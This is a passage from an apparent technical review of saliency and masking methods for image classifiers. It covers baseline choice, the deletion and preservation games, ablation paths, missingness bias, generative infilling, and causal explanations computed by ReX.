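Sturmfels and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that the connection may explain why SmoothGrad maps look smooth. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph have similar values, so a network can rely on one of them and ignore the rest. Adding independent noise to every pixel destroys this similarity, so the network may have to rely on more than one of them.

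SmoothGrad can't correct for a bad baseline either. When Kindermans and colleagues combined it with methods that failed their test, the combinations failed too. SmoothGrad also introduces some noise, because its random changes to the image push some pixels below black or above white. *AdaptGrad* (2024) attributes part of the remaining speckle to these impossible values and puts their share at up to 12.6%.

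Goh and colleagues' SmoothTaylor multiplies by x − x', as expected gradients does, but takes the gradient at the noisy image, as SmoothGrad does. Their derivation assumes that the noisy copies score about the same as the target. Under that assumption, the attributions add up to roughly zero, so the method describes how the score behaves around the target. The saliency problem instead involves a baseline with a much lower score.

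### Which baseline scores best

Sturmfels and colleagues compared the baselines on 1,000 photographs that the network had classified correctly. They removed the highest-ranked pixels step by step and tracked the score of the correct class, which should fall quickly if the map ranks the right pixels highest. To remove a pixel, they replaced it either with the average colour or with its value in a blurred copy. Training photographs and uniform noise did better than most other baselines. The blurred baseline did just as well when the test used blur, but using blur in both the baseline and the test may have favoured it.

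In another test, Sturmfels and colleagues covered a box around each map's centre of mass. All the baselines did about equally well, and only slightly better than random maps. This is probably because the object is usually in the middle of the photograph, so even a random map has its centre in the right place. The researchers reached no conclusion about which baseline is best. They used 500 samples for each, although single-colour baselines need fewer, and tried only one setting each for the blur and the Gaussian noise.

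Goh and colleagues got a similar result on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. They replaced the most important blocks of pixels with random noise and measured the area under the curve of the classifier's score as it fell, where lower is better. With the DenseNet121 network, integrated gradients scored 23.63 with a baseline of zeros, 21.51 with one noise image and 21.43 with an average over twenty. Almost all of the improvement came from using the first noise image. Averaging mainly made the maps less speckled: their measure of roughness was 1.52 for zeros, 1.62 for one noise image and 1.39 for twenty. The test doesn't settle whether noise is a better baseline in general, because it also uses random noise to remove pixels.

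In 2026, Kim and colleagues tested their Spectral IG with three baselines, using 500 ImageNet photographs and the ResNet18 network. They measured the results with DiffID, which they also used in their comparison of paths. DiffID is the score for restoring pixels in order of importance minus the score for removing them, so higher is better. The subtraction is meant to partly cancel any distortion from feeding the network altered images, since it affects both tests.

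| Method | Zero image | Mean colour | Blurred copy | Range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Integrated gradients | 0.156 | 0.272 | 0.304 | 0.147 |
| Guided IG | 0.254 | 0.332 | 0.288 | 0.078 |
| Spectral IG | 0.345 | 0.325 | 0.314 | 0.032 |

Integrated gradients nearly doubles its score when the baseline is a blurred copy of the input instead of the zero image. Spectral IG leads integrated gradients by 0.189 with the zero image but by only 0.010 with the blurred copy, so much of the apparent benefit of a better path disappears with a better baseline.

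Kim and colleagues conclude that their path is robust to the choice of baseline, and the small range supports this, at least for one network and three baselines. Spectral IG also has the highest average. But the ranking of the methods changes with the baseline. Guided IG beats integrated gradients with the zero image, loses to it with the blurred copy, and beats both integrated gradients and Spectral IG with the mean colour. Integrated gradients does best with the blurred copy, Guided IG with the mean colour and Spectral IG with the zero image. Kim and colleagues used the zero image in their main experiments, including those on Spectral IG's one adjustable setting, and this may have helped Spectral IG in those experiments. A comparison of attribution methods that uses a single baseline, as most of theirs did, partly measures how well that baseline suits each path.

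## Replacing part of the image with the baseline

Instead of dividing the difference in score among the pixels, we can mix the two images and look for the part of the target that the label depends on. A mask describes the mixture. It gives each pixel i a number mᵢ between 0 and 1, and the mixed image has the value

(1 − mᵢ) × xᵢ + mᵢ × x'ᵢ

at that pixel. Where the mask is 0 we see the target, and where it is 1 we see the baseline. The grey square that Zeiler and Fergus slid across their photographs was a simple mask whose shape they fixed in advance. Later methods search for the shape. Their answer is a region of the image, not a number for every pixel.

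### The deletion and preservation games

Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, set up the search as two optimisation problems, which they call games. In the deletion game, we look for the smallest region whose replacement makes the class score collapse. In the preservation game, we look for the smallest region that keeps the score high when the baseline replaces everything else. If F(m) is the score of the mixed image, the two games are to minimise

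Deletion: λ × Σ mᵢ + F(m)

Preservation: λ × Σ (1 − mᵢ) − F(m)

Fong and Vedaldi number their masks the other way round, with 1 for the target. The constant λ is the penalty per pixel for replacing pixels in the deletion game and for keeping them in the preservation game. Gradient descent solves either game. It calculates how the result would change with each mask value, adjusts all the values slightly, and repeats this about 300 times. Because all the values change together, the search can find regions that matter only in combination, which a single sliding square would miss.

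For the two-pixel classifier with the reversed baseline (1, 0), the mixed image is (m₁, 1 − m₂) and its score is (1 − m₁) × (1 − m₂). Replacing either pixel brings the score to 0, so the deletion game has two equally good solutions. In the preservation game, keeping both pixels gives a score of 1 with a penalty of 2λ, so the best mask keeps both if λ is below 0.5 and neither if λ is higher. With a black baseline, both games select only the right pixel. The left pixel is black in both the image and the baseline, so replacing it changes nothing, and a mask misses its role just as an attribution does.

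The two games can give regions of very different sizes. *Interpretable and Fine-Grained Visual Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) reports that the deletion game generally selects fewer pixels, because destroying the evidence for a class takes fewer pixels than maintaining it. In *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*, Dabkowski and Gal (2017) show a photograph of seals where the opposite happens. Part of one seal's face, with the whiskers, was enough for the classifier to be over 90% confident, while removing all the evidence required removing a much larger region. Removing one feature is enough when a classifier needs several together, as the two-pixel classifier does, but all of them must be removed when any one is sufficient for the classification.

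Dabkowski and Gal therefore combined the games by looking for a region such that the classifier still predicts the class when the rest of the image is replaced, but not when the region itself is replaced. They also trained a second network to predict the mask directly. This network can process over a hundred images per second, whereas searching for a mask takes a hundred or more steps per image.

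An advantage of masks is that anyone can check them by editing the photograph. For a picture labelled "chocolate sauce", Fong and Vedaldi found that the mask covered a spoon and not the jar of sauce. Blurring the spoon by hand lowered the "chocolate sauce" score more than blurring the jar did. They suggest that the ImageNet photographs of chocolate sauce contain more spoons than jars, which seemed true of the ones they looked at. In another photograph, an older method highlighted the back bumper of a truck, but blurring the bumper raised the "truck" score from 0.717 to 0.850.

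### Masks of a fixed area

The choice of the weight λ is hard to justify. Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019) point out in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* that the score, the area of the mask and its smoothness have no common unit. Different weights give different masks, and we have no clear way to compare the masks.

They solve this by fixing the area. For a given fraction of the image, they search for the mask that keeps that much of the target and has the highest score. To enforce the area, they sort the mask's values and penalise any difference from a sorted list with the right proportion of zeros and ones. They repeat this for several areas between 5% and 80%. The explanation is the mask with the smallest area that reaches a chosen score, which they set to the score of the whole photograph.

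This mask is called extremal because no smaller region would have been enough. That is a claim about every smaller mask, so it depends on the search having found the best mask of each size, which gradient descent can't guarantee. In the two-pixel classifier, we can check every possibility. The smallest sufficient area is 100% of the image with the reversed baseline and 50% with the black one, and neither result depends on how heavily we penalize area.

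In one photograph of a porcupine, keeping about 15% of the image gave a higher score than keeping all of it, so the rest of the image was lowering the score. Fong and colleagues also tested whether larger masks score higher until they reach the sufficient area. This held for 98.45% of ImageNet's validation photographs. The method still involves some arbitrary choices, and Sagemüller and Verdier count at least five fixed constants in its examples.

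### Ablation paths

An ablation path is a series of masks that gradually replaces the whole target with the baseline. At time t, the mask is φ(t), and it has to meet three conditions:

- It is 0 everywhere at t = 0 and 1 everywhere at t = 1.
- Its value at a pixel never goes down.
- Its average over the image is t, so the replaced area grows at a constant speed.

The last condition is only a convention, because we can re-time any path that meets the other two. The second condition has more effect. Fong and colleagues find each mask separately, so a pixel can be in the 5% mask but not in the 10% mask. On an ablation path, a pixel that has been replaced with the baseline stays replaced.

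Sagemüller and Verdier judge a path by its retaining score, the average class score along the way:

Retaining score = ∫₀¹ F(image at time t) dt

If the target scores 1 and the baseline 0, a high retaining score means the path replaced a lot of the image before the classification changed. The pixels replaced last on the best path should be the important ones. The dissipating score is 1 minus the same average, so it is highest for paths that lose the class fastest.

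With two pixels, we can calculate these scores by hand. If both pixels change together towards the reversed baseline, the image at time t is (t, 1 − t). Its score is (1 − t)², which averages 0.33. If the left pixel changes first, the score falls from 1 to 0 by t = 0.5 and stays there, so its average is 0.25.

| Order of replacement | Retaining score, reversed baseline | Retaining score, black baseline |
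| --- | --- | --- |
| Both together | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Left pixel first | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Right pixel first | 0.25 | 0.25 |

With the black baseline, the best retaining path replaces the left-hand pixel first and the best dissipating path replaces the right-hand pixel first, so both show that the right-hand pixel matters more. With the reversed baseline, neither score depends on which pixel is replaced first, and the dissipating score is high either way.

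One might expect that the features a dissipating path removes first are always the ones a retaining path keeps longest. Sagemüller and Verdier found that this often fails. In some photographs almost any feature is enough to keep the class, and in others removing almost anything loses it. They offer two scores that consider both at once:

- The contrastive score adds the retaining score of a path to the dissipating score of its opposite, which shows the target wherever the path shows the baseline. A path does well if what it keeps preserves the class and what it discards would not.
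- The boundary-straddling score uses two paths, one retaining and one dissipating, and rewards them for staying similar. Ideally this gives two almost identical images at each time, one on each side of the decision boundary, and their difference shows what the classifier responds to.

The contrastive score can't break every tie. For the two-pixel classifier with the reversed baseline, it equals 1 for every possible path.

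### Earlier methods as special cases

Suppose we follow the straight path of integrated gradients but replace an extra fraction ε of pixel i at every point. The pixel moves by ε × (x'ᵢ − xᵢ), and the score changes by that amount times the slope. Averaged over the path, the change is −ε × IGᵢ. An integrated gradients attribution is therefore the rate at which the retaining score falls when we replace a pixel sooner. Sagemüller and Verdier's search starts from the straight path and uses this kind of information to improve it, so we could see integrated gradients as the first step of a longer search.

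Maximising the retaining score corresponds to the preservation game when the classifier outputs only 0 or 1. If the path crosses the decision boundary once, at time t*, the score is 1 before t* and 0 afterwards, so the retaining score is t*. Because the replaced area grows at a constant speed, t* is also the fraction of the image replaced at that time. Maximising the retaining score therefore means replacing as much of the image as possible without losing the class, which is the aim of the preservation game.

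These connections show how the methods are related, but they don't show that the more general one gives better explanations.

### The pointing game

One rough check, the pointing game, counts a hit if the highest point of a saliency map lies on an object of the right class. Sagemüller and Verdier reduced their paths to single maps and ran this test with ResNet50 on 1,000 images from each of two collections of labelled photographs, VOC07 and COCO14. They compared their results with Grad-CAM, an older method that makes a coarse map from the activity of a late layer, and with always pointing at the centre of the image. Images are classed as difficult if they contain several classes and the object in question is small.

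| Method | VOC07, all | VOC07, difficult | COCO14, all | COCO14, difficult |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ablation paths | 84.3% | 64.8% | 49.3% | 41.0% |
| Grad-CAM | 90.5% | 80.4% | 57.1% | 49.2% |
| Centre of the image | 70.9% | 41.9% | 26.0% | 15.4% |

Ablation paths clearly do better than the centre, but Grad-CAM does better still in every test, by almost 16 points on the difficult VOC07 images. The comparison slightly favours ablation paths, because Sagemüller and Verdier chose their best variant on the first 100 of these images. Simpler variants did much worse. A single retaining path scored 44.0% on the first 100 VOC07 images, where the centre scored 71.4%. Extremal masks came closer to Grad-CAM in Fong and colleagues' own tests on the full collections, scoring 88.9% against Grad-CAM's 90.4% on VOC07 and 56.5% against 57.3% on COCO14.

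A miss isn't always an error in the method, since the classifier may have used the background. Sagemüller and Verdier suggest that the lower accuracy could partly reflect greater sensitivity to odd behaviour by the classifier, though they don't claim to know. Their method is also slow, because each path takes about 50 steps with some 20 runs of the classifier per step, or around 1,000 runs in total. But it produces a sequence of edited images that a user can browse, each with its own score.

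### Masks that fool the classifier

A mask can do very well in these games without showing anything about the original label. An unconstrained search for a mask tends to find adversarial changes, which are tiny alterations that switch the predicted class. In one of Fong and Vedaldi's photographs, the mask added swirls along the rim of a cup. In another, it added sharp shapes to the sky when it should have deleted a pole. Dabkowski and Gal show a mask that stops the classifier from recognising a tabby cat, though the change to the photograph is almost invisible.

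The deletion game seems more vulnerable than the preservation game. Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, suspect this is because a deletion mask can succeed by raising the score of any of the 999 other ImageNet classes, while a preservation mask has to support one particular class.

The usual remedy is to make the mask smooth, so that it can't contain fine patterns. Fong and Vedaldi optimised a coarse mask of 28 by 28 values and enlarged it, penalised abrupt changes between neighbouring values, and shifted the mask randomly by a few pixels during the search so that its effect couldn't depend on exact alignment. Sagemüller and Verdier blurred every mask after each step.

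Smoothing helps only up to a point, and the right amount isn't known in advance. Too much hides small features and can move the result. In one of Sagemüller and Verdier's examples, a heavily smoothed map for a dog moved towards the corner of the photograph, and its highest point lay in front of the dog's nose. Smoothing can favour a corner because most of the mask's edge then lies outside the picture, where it doesn't count as roughness.

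They suggest watching for suspiciously high scores. With little smoothing, many of their boundary-straddling paths scored above 0.5. This group disappeared once the blur reached 5 pixels, and accuracy in the pointing game peaked at 7 pixels. Checking for such scores is useful when nobody has marked the objects by hand, although the evidence comes from 100 images and one classifier.

### Half-blended images

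Smooth masks also cause a problem because they contain many values between 0 and 1. Sagemüller and Verdier compare the result to a picture of a person half blended into a hallway, which we would say looks like a ghost rather than half a person. A classifier probably wasn't trained on images like this and may put them in an unrelated class. The best retaining path for the two-pixel classifier with the reversed baseline consists entirely of such blends.

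Their remedy is to push every mask value slightly towards 0 or 1 after each step. But a mask of only zeros and ones has hard edges, and hard edges are what smoothing was meant to prevent. Fong and colleagues deal with this by changing how they smooth. Ordinary blurring replaces each value with an average of its neighbours, so an isolated 1 shrinks. They take a maximum instead:

m(u) = max over v of k(u − v) × m̄(v)

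Here m̄ is the mask before smoothing, with 1 marking a pixel to keep, and k is a bump that equals 1 at its centre and fades with distance. Pixels marked 1 stay at 1 and the mask fades gradually around them, so the image blends with the baseline only near the edges of the kept region.

*Explaining Image Classifiers with Multiscale Directional Image Representation* (2022) splits the image into shearlets, which are patterns of different sizes and directions, and masks those instead of pixels. It proves that masking shearlets can't create new edges in an idealised image with unlimited resolution. Its experiments suggest that this also holds for digital images.

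### Fillings that look like something

Even with a well-shaped mask, we have to fill the removed region with something, and the fill can itself act as evidence for a class. Dabkowski and Gal warn that if we paint a region green, the classifier may respond as if the region were grass and raise the score of classes that often appear with grass, such as "giraffe".

Rosenzweig, Cvetković and Rosenzweig (2021) report in *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with Nonlinear Saliency Maps* that once a plain colour covers more than about 20% of an image's pixels, classifiers label it as a puzzle piece or something similar, whatever it shows. They blurred the unwanted pixels instead, which mostly worked. But in two of their examples, blurring the pixels that mattered for "goldfish" and "swimming trunks" raised the scores for those classes, perhaps because neither class depends on fine detail.

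In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) named this problem missingness bias and measured it on 10,000 ImageNet photographs. They blacked out patches of 16 by 16 pixels and recorded how the predictions of a ResNet-50 changed. By the time a quarter of each image was blacked out, the changed predictions had little to do with what was still visible. With half blacked out, the predictions were concentrated in a few classes such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". The prediction often changed even when the researchers removed the least relevant patches first.

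This makes explanations depend heavily on the filling. Jain and colleagues tested LIME with eight filling colours. LIME is a popular method that scores each region of an image by the effect of switching it on and off. For the ResNet, the top regions for two different colours overlapped hardly more than random selections would. Removing the regions that LIME ranked highest also changed the label no faster than removing random ones.

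### Filling the gap with a plausible picture

If strange fillings are the problem, a natural solution is to use a realistic one. Chang and colleagues ask what the classifier would say if it hadn't seen a region at all. To estimate this, they use a generative model, a network that has learned to complete pictures. If r is the hidden region, the score without it is

F(image without r) = average of F over plausible fillings of r, given the rest of the image

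FIDO gives each pixel a probability of being kept. It uses these probabilities to draw many masks containing only zeros and ones, so no pixel is partly blended. It then fills in the removed pixels and adjusts the probabilities. The process takes about a minute per photograph.

Chang and colleagues compared fillings with a measure from Dabkowski and Gal, which crops the image to the selected region and is lower (better) when the crop is small and its class probability is high. The strongest generative model scored −0.021, against 0.766 for blur and 0.836 for the average colour. But when they used the maps to draw boxes around objects, the generative model had an error of 57.0%, against 51.6% for blur. They expected something like this, because a few informative pixels needn't cover the whole object. They also acknowledge that the explanation can be only as good as the generative model.

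Even a better generative model can restore the feature that caused the classification. Suppose that a classifier recognises huskies by the snow around them. If we hide the snow, the generative model fills the region with snow again, because huskies in photographs usually stand on snow. The classifier's score stays high, so the saliency map doesn't highlight the snow. A black filling would at least have removed it. The preservation game could give a worse result. Keeping only the dog's head might be enough for the generative model to restore the snow, and the map would then highlight the head, which the classifier ignores.

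*Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (2022) describes a similar case with ships. When the researchers hid the water, a filling based on the data put it back, because ships in the dataset are always on water. This is a serious objection, because one of the main reasons for making saliency maps is to find such shortcuts. Testing whether a classifier has learned a coincidence from its training photographs requires pictures that break the coincidence, but a generative model trained on similar photographs has learned to preserve it.

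Newer work gives the generative model instructions. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) uses Stable Diffusion, which generates images from text, to fill the removed region with the classifier's second-choice class. This stops the model from rebuilding the first choice. The paper fills at most half of the image, because beyond that the model often adds another object instead, and it uses only classes that Stable Diffusion can generate. *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (2025) replaces seals with plausible ice or water to test a detector. Its instructions specify a natural background and exclude the removed class. Such instructions would keep the husky from reappearing, but they would keep out the snow only if someone already suspected that the classifier was relying on it.

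Picard and colleagues found a more general conflict between removing information from an image and keeping the image similar to ordinary ones. They measured removal by how far the classifier's raw scores fell, and similarity by how closely the network's response to the altered image resembled its response to ordinary images. None of the existing fillings they tested did well on both measures, and filling the gap with a generated picture didn't resolve the conflict.

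### Leaving patches out

Some classifiers don't need baseline pixels to replace the part of the image we remove. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and processes them as a set, along with each patch's position, so we can delete a patch without replacing it. A convolutional network such as ResNet-50 can't do this because its filters slide across a complete grid of pixels.

Jain and colleagues repeated their tests on a vision transformer of similar size. Its classification often stayed the same even with large parts of the image missing, and when it changed, the new class was usually a related one. For instance, the transformer classified a flatworm with missing patches as a sea slug, while the ResNet classified it as a "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" or "cliff dwelling", depending on which patches were missing. LIME's explanations for the transformer also did better than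 random ones. Because the missing patches were not filled in, these explanations could not vary with the filling colour.

Leaving patches out of the input comes closer to real absence than any baseline image does. Leaving out a patch of a black cat's fur is different from painting it black, so the fur can get credit for the classification. This method also avoids the husky problem, because nothing puts the snow back. But it removes whole patches, so it can't separate features within a patch, and it helps only if the classifier we want to explain is a transformer.

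For convolutional networks, Jain and colleagues found that training with half of the patches blacked out removes much of the bias. But the retrained network is a different classifier and may not use the same features as the original. Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022) propose layer masking, which reduces the bias in existing convolutional networks. They point out that a mask's shape can affect the classification as well as its colour, so a classifier may still predict "dog" when a dog-shaped region is masked.

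*Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) leaves the network unchanged and rescales its outputs instead. This could correct a general bias towards classes such as "maze". But if the network has stopped using the visible part of the photograph, rescaling its outputs is unlikely to recover that information.

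## When the pixels found count as a cause

The deletion and preservation games find pixels that a label depends on, but they don't define when those pixels count as its cause. Hana Chockler and her colleagues at King's College London have applied a definition from the theory of actual causality to image classifiers. The definition is precise, but it assumes the baseline has already been chosen.

### Actual causes

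The simplest test of a cause is the but-for test, under which a spark caused a fire if there would have been no fire without the spark. The test fails when something else would have produced the same effect. In an example that Chockler and Halpern (2024) retell in *Explaining Image Classifiers*, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, but Billy's would otherwise have shattered it a moment later. Suzy's throw caused the bottle to break, but it doesn't pass the test because the bottle would have broken anyway.

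Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl published a definition in 2005 that handles such cases, and Halpern revised it in 2015. They describe a situation with variables, and with equations that specify how some variables depend on others. In the revised version, a set of facts is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

1. The facts and the outcome both occurred.
2. Changing the facts would have prevented the outcome, if necessary while we hold some other facts as they actually were.
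3. No smaller part of the set would meet condition 2.

In the bottle example, we hold fixed that Billy's rock never hit the bottle. If Suzy then doesn't throw, the bottle stays whole, so her throw is an actual cause of the bottle breaking.

### Pixels as switches

In *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers*, Chockler, Kelly and colleagues (2026) treat each pixel of the target as a switch. When the switch is on, the pixel has its own value. When it is off, the pixel has a masking value, which comes from the baseline. The outcome is whether the classifier's top label is the same as for the whole target. No switch affects another, so holding other facts fixed makes no difference, and the definition reduces to a but-for test on sets of pixels. Three terms follow from this setup:

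- A sufficient set restores the label when we switch on only these pixels and leave all others masked, and no smaller part of it does so.
- A necessary set removes the label when we mask only these pixels in the target, and again no smaller part does so.
- A pixel's degree of responsibility is 1/n, where n is the number of pixels in the smallest sufficient set that contains it. If no sufficient set contains the pixel, its responsibility is 0.

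Chockler and colleagues use a sufficient set as their explanation. They prove that masking the pixels in this set is an actual cause of the fully masked image lacking the label. If we apply Halpern's definition to the target's own label, we get the necessary sets instead.

Suppose the two-pixel classifier labels an image "step" when F = right × (1 − left) is at least 0.5. The target is (0, 1), as before.

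| Filling (left, right) | Score when fully masked | Sufficient sets | Necessary sets | Responsibility (left, right) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (0, 0), black | 0 | Right | Right | 0, 1 |
| (1, 1), white | 0 | Left | Left | 1, 0 |
| (1, 0), reversed | 0 | Both together | Either one | ½, ½ |
| (0.4, 0.6), a faint step | 0.36 | Either one | Both together | 1, 1 |
| (0.2, 0.9), a weaker step | 0.72 | The empty set | None | 0, 0 |

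The cause therefore depends on the baseline here too, just as the attributions did.

The last row shows why the baseline has to be neutral in at least one sense. The classifier already labels the fully masked image a "step", so we don't have to restore any pixels, and the explanation is the empty set. Chockler and colleagues allow this case in their definition, but in their proof about actual causes they assume that the fully masked image has a different label. This requirement is weak, since black and white both meet it even though each shows half of what the classifier responds to.

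The empty set could be the answer for real classifiers too. A ResNet-50 often labels heavily blacked-out photographs "maze", so a photograph of a real maze might need few or no pixels to keep its label. The problem is more serious for labels that mean something is absent. A classifier that labels a brain scan "no tumor" would probably give a blank image the same label.

Chockler and Halpern think the theory can still explain such a label. They would choose pixels that make the label hold with very high probability across scans of patients with suspected tumours. The explanation would then have to include pixels from all the likely sites. A simpler option is a net of pixels that can't belong to a tumour, spaced more closely than the width of the smallest possible tumour. They also suggest restricting the question to suspicious regions by setting the rest to white "or some other neutral color",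 but they don't say what makes a colour neutral.

### How ReX searches

Finding exact sufficient sets is impractical. Just to confirm that a set of 20 pixels has no smaller sufficient part, we might have to test over a million subsets. Chockler and colleagues prove that the problem is co-NP-complete, which means that no known method solves every case quickly. Their program ReX approximates the answer using only the classifier's output:

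1. Divide the image at random into four rectangles, called superpixels.
2. Mask the superpixels in every combination and record which of the resulting images keep the label. Apart from the whole image and the fully masked one, there are 14 combinations.
3. Give each superpixel a degree of responsibility and discard those with none.
4. Divide the remaining superpixels into four again and repeat. If two superpixels are needed together, keep one intact while dividing the other. Stop when a superpixel has fewer than 10 pixels or when all four have the same responsibility.
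5. Start again from a new random division, 20 times by default, and average the results into a map.
6. Begin with a fully masked image and restore pixels in order of responsibility until the label returns. The restored pixels are the explanation.

The last step guarantees that the pixels are sufficient, but not that every one of them is needed.

ReX's definition of responsibility has changed. In *Compositional Explanations for Image Classifiers*, Chockler, Kroening and Sun (2021) defined it as 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other pixels we must mask before masking this one changes the label. The old and new definitions treat redundant pixels in opposite ways. When both pixels are needed, as with the reversed filling, the old formula gives each a responsibility of 1 and the new one gives ½. When either pixel is enough, as with the faint step, the old formula gives each ½ and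 the new one gives 1. The pseudocode published in 2026 still uses 1/(k + 1), so the program's ranking may not follow the new definition exactly.

To compare ReX with other methods, the researchers restored pixels in the order of each method's ranking until the label returned. The table gives the average share of the image they had to restore for ImageNet photographs.

| Method | ResNet50 | ConvNeXt | ViT |
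| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ReX | 3.3% | 2.9% | 16.9% |
| Grad-CAM | 4.9% | 3.4% | 62.8% |
| LIME | 6.5% | 4.9% | 22.5% |
| Integrated gradients | 40.6% | 34.1% | 47.1% |

ReX needed the fewest pixels on all three networks. Chockler and colleagues say its explanations average 3% to 5% of the image, which fits the results for ResNet50 and ConvNeXt. But for the vision transformer, ViT, the averages were 14% to 22%, depending on the dataset. ReX took about 6 seconds per image, and Grad-CAM took about 4.

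Small explanations have fewer superfluous pixels, but comparing the methods by size favours ReX, the only one designed to find small sufficient sets. Integrated gradients may also do badly because its top pixels are scattered, and a classifier can probably recognise an object more easily from a compact patch than from the same number of isolated pixels.

In another test, the researchers added black patches to photographs without changing the label. With ResNet50, 97% of ReX's explanation lay outside the patches, compared with 85% to 92% for the other methods. The researchers also checked explanations against outlines of the objects, with mixed results. On one dataset, 64% of ReX's explanation lay on the object, twice Grad-CAM's share. On another, ReX had 62%, behind Grad-CAM at 67% and LIME at 65%.

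### One brain, different causes

ReX normally uses a masking value of 0. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) still describes this as typical. Navaratnarajah, Martin and colleagues (2025) tried other values in *3D ReX*, which extends the program to three-dimensional brain scans. They trained a network on scans of 655 stroke patients and 581 healthy people, and it was 97% accurate on new scans. They then compared three fillings:

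- With zeros, the explanations mostly lay on or near the lesion, the area the stroke had damaged.
- With patches from a healthy person's scan, the explanations lay in a different part of the brain, away from the lesion.
- With the average brightness of the stroke patients' scans, the method gave no interpretable result.

A doctor who saw only the first result would conclude that the network had found the lesion. The second result makes this less certain, and Navaratnarajah and colleagues suggest that the network may rely on a more complex set of regions.

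The network may also have learned to recognise differences between scanners, because the patients' scans came from one collection and the healthy scans from another. The researchers aligned all the scans to the same template, but scanner differences could remain. If the network had learned them, inserting a piece from almost anywhere in a patient's scan into a healthy scan could be enough to make the network classify it as "stroke". A baseline of zeros might not reveal this, because zeros don't resemble either collection. This remains a guess, since the evaluation was small and the researchers say their findings need confirmation on a larger dataset.

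### Enough for the label but not for the score

A set of pixels can restore the label without restoring its original probability, because with 1,000 classes even a very low probability can be the highest. In *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, Kelly and Chockler (2025) show a photograph that ResNet50 labels "washbasin" with a probability of 0.6. A tiny sufficient set of its pixels keeps this label, but with a probability of only 0.04.

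They therefore define a complete set as one that is both sufficient and necessary, and let the user also require a minimum score. (This is unrelated to the completeness of attributions.) For the washbasin, a complete set with a high score reached 0.757, above the score of the whole photograph. Masking this set changed the label to "toilet seat". To bring the score back to exactly 0.6, they had to add pixels that lowered it, which they call adjustment pixels. The final set covered 82% of the photograph.

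Across three networks and three datasets, ReX's sufficient sets covered about 4% of the image on average, while the sets that also reproduced the original score covered about 53%. A 4% explanation therefore does not mean that the classifier ignores the other 96%.

A sufficient set of pixels can stop being sufficient when we show more of the photograph. ResNet50 recognised a ladybug from one such set, but changed the label to a young newt when at most 20 more pixels from the same photograph were added. It labelled the whole photograph a ladybug. So a set is called sufficient if it is enough when all the other pixels are masked in one particular way.

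Kelly and Chockler also define a stricter version, in which the pixels must keep the label under every masking in a chosen collection. This makes the explanation less dependent on one baseline, but the user still has to choose the collection. An even stricter version would require the label to stay the same whatever values the remaining pixels take. Chockler and colleagues reject this for photographs because they think the results are much less intuitive.

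These explanations pass Kindermans and colleagues' test of input invariance only if the masking values shift along with the image, just as the baseline must shift for integrated gradients.

### Different classifiers, different pixels

Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025) used ReX to compare 15 classifiers on 1,000 ImageNet photographs in *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*. The average sufficient set ranged from 5% of the image for a large ConvNeXt network to 25% for an Inception network. The sets were about 2.6 percentage points larger when the classifier got the label wrong.

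The sets also lay in different places. The researchers measured overlap with the Dice coefficient, which is 0 for sets with no pixels in common and 1 for identical sets. Among the best networks of each type, the sets from two networks had an average overlap of only 0.14 to 0.30, even on photographs they all labelled correctly.

Kelly and colleagues suspect that very small sets may be a sign of overfitting, where a network has learned its training images too closely. They also acknowledge that nearly every masked image is unlike the training data, so a small set may instead mean that the network is robust to masking. These explanations are hard to separate when masked pixels are filled in only one way. The low overlap also doesn't prove that the networks use different features. If several sets in a photograph are sufficient for both networks, ReX could still rank a different one first for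 each.

### Whether pixels are independent

The switch model assumes that pixels are causally independent. In *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers*, Chockler, Kelly and Kroening (2023) defend this assumption against the objection that features in photographs are correlated. A cat's ear usually appears near an eye because both belong to the cat, but covering either one in a photograph doesn't change the pixels that show the other.

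This is a good answer for questions about the classifier, since we can set its inputs however we like. But it doesn't show that the resulting images are a fair test, because a network can respond strangely to an image that shows an ear without an eye. The same researchers acknowledge that the independence assumption fails for some other kinds of data, such as tables and spectra.

Chockler and Halpern are less confident about images. They imagine two pixels where switching on the first switches off the second, much as Suzy's rock pre-empts Billy's. They think some pixels may well be causally connected and consider this an open problem for every current method.

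A pixel can also be a cause of the label without being a sign of the object. Suppose one pixel records a signal plus the background light, and another records only the background light. A good classifier would subtract the second from the first, so the second pixel affects the score even though it reveals nothing about the object on its own. *Explainable AI needs formalization* criticises popular attribution methods, including integrated gradients and Shapley values, for giving importance to such variables. For the saliency problem, giving the second pixel importance is correct, because the classifier uses it. But its importance on the map isn't evidence that it shows part of the object.

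### Several sufficient sets

If a photograph has several sufficient sets, speaking of "the" cause is misleading. Chockler, Kelly and Kroening found three separate explanations for why ResNet50 labels a photograph of a tennis player "racket". Two included parts of the racket and had probabilities of about 0.23. The third was a piece of the player's shorts, with a probability of 0.25. A tool that stopped after finding the racket would have missed the shorts.

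The classifier labels the image a racket even when everything except the shorts is masked. That is worrying, but the shorts may not have influenced the label of the whole photograph. To find out, we would have to mask the shorts and leave the rest visible.

The number of explanations can grow exponentially with the number of pixels. For instance, if a classifier needs any 10 of 20 pixels, there are 184,756 sufficient sets of 10, and no reason to prefer one. The program MULTEX therefore searches ReX's map for a limited number of sets that overlap little or not at all.

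The baseline can also create alternative sets of sufficient pixels. When the faint step is used as filling, either pixel of the two-pixel classifier is enough to produce the classification, but only because the filling supplies part of the other pixel's value, and neither is enough alone when the filling is reversed.

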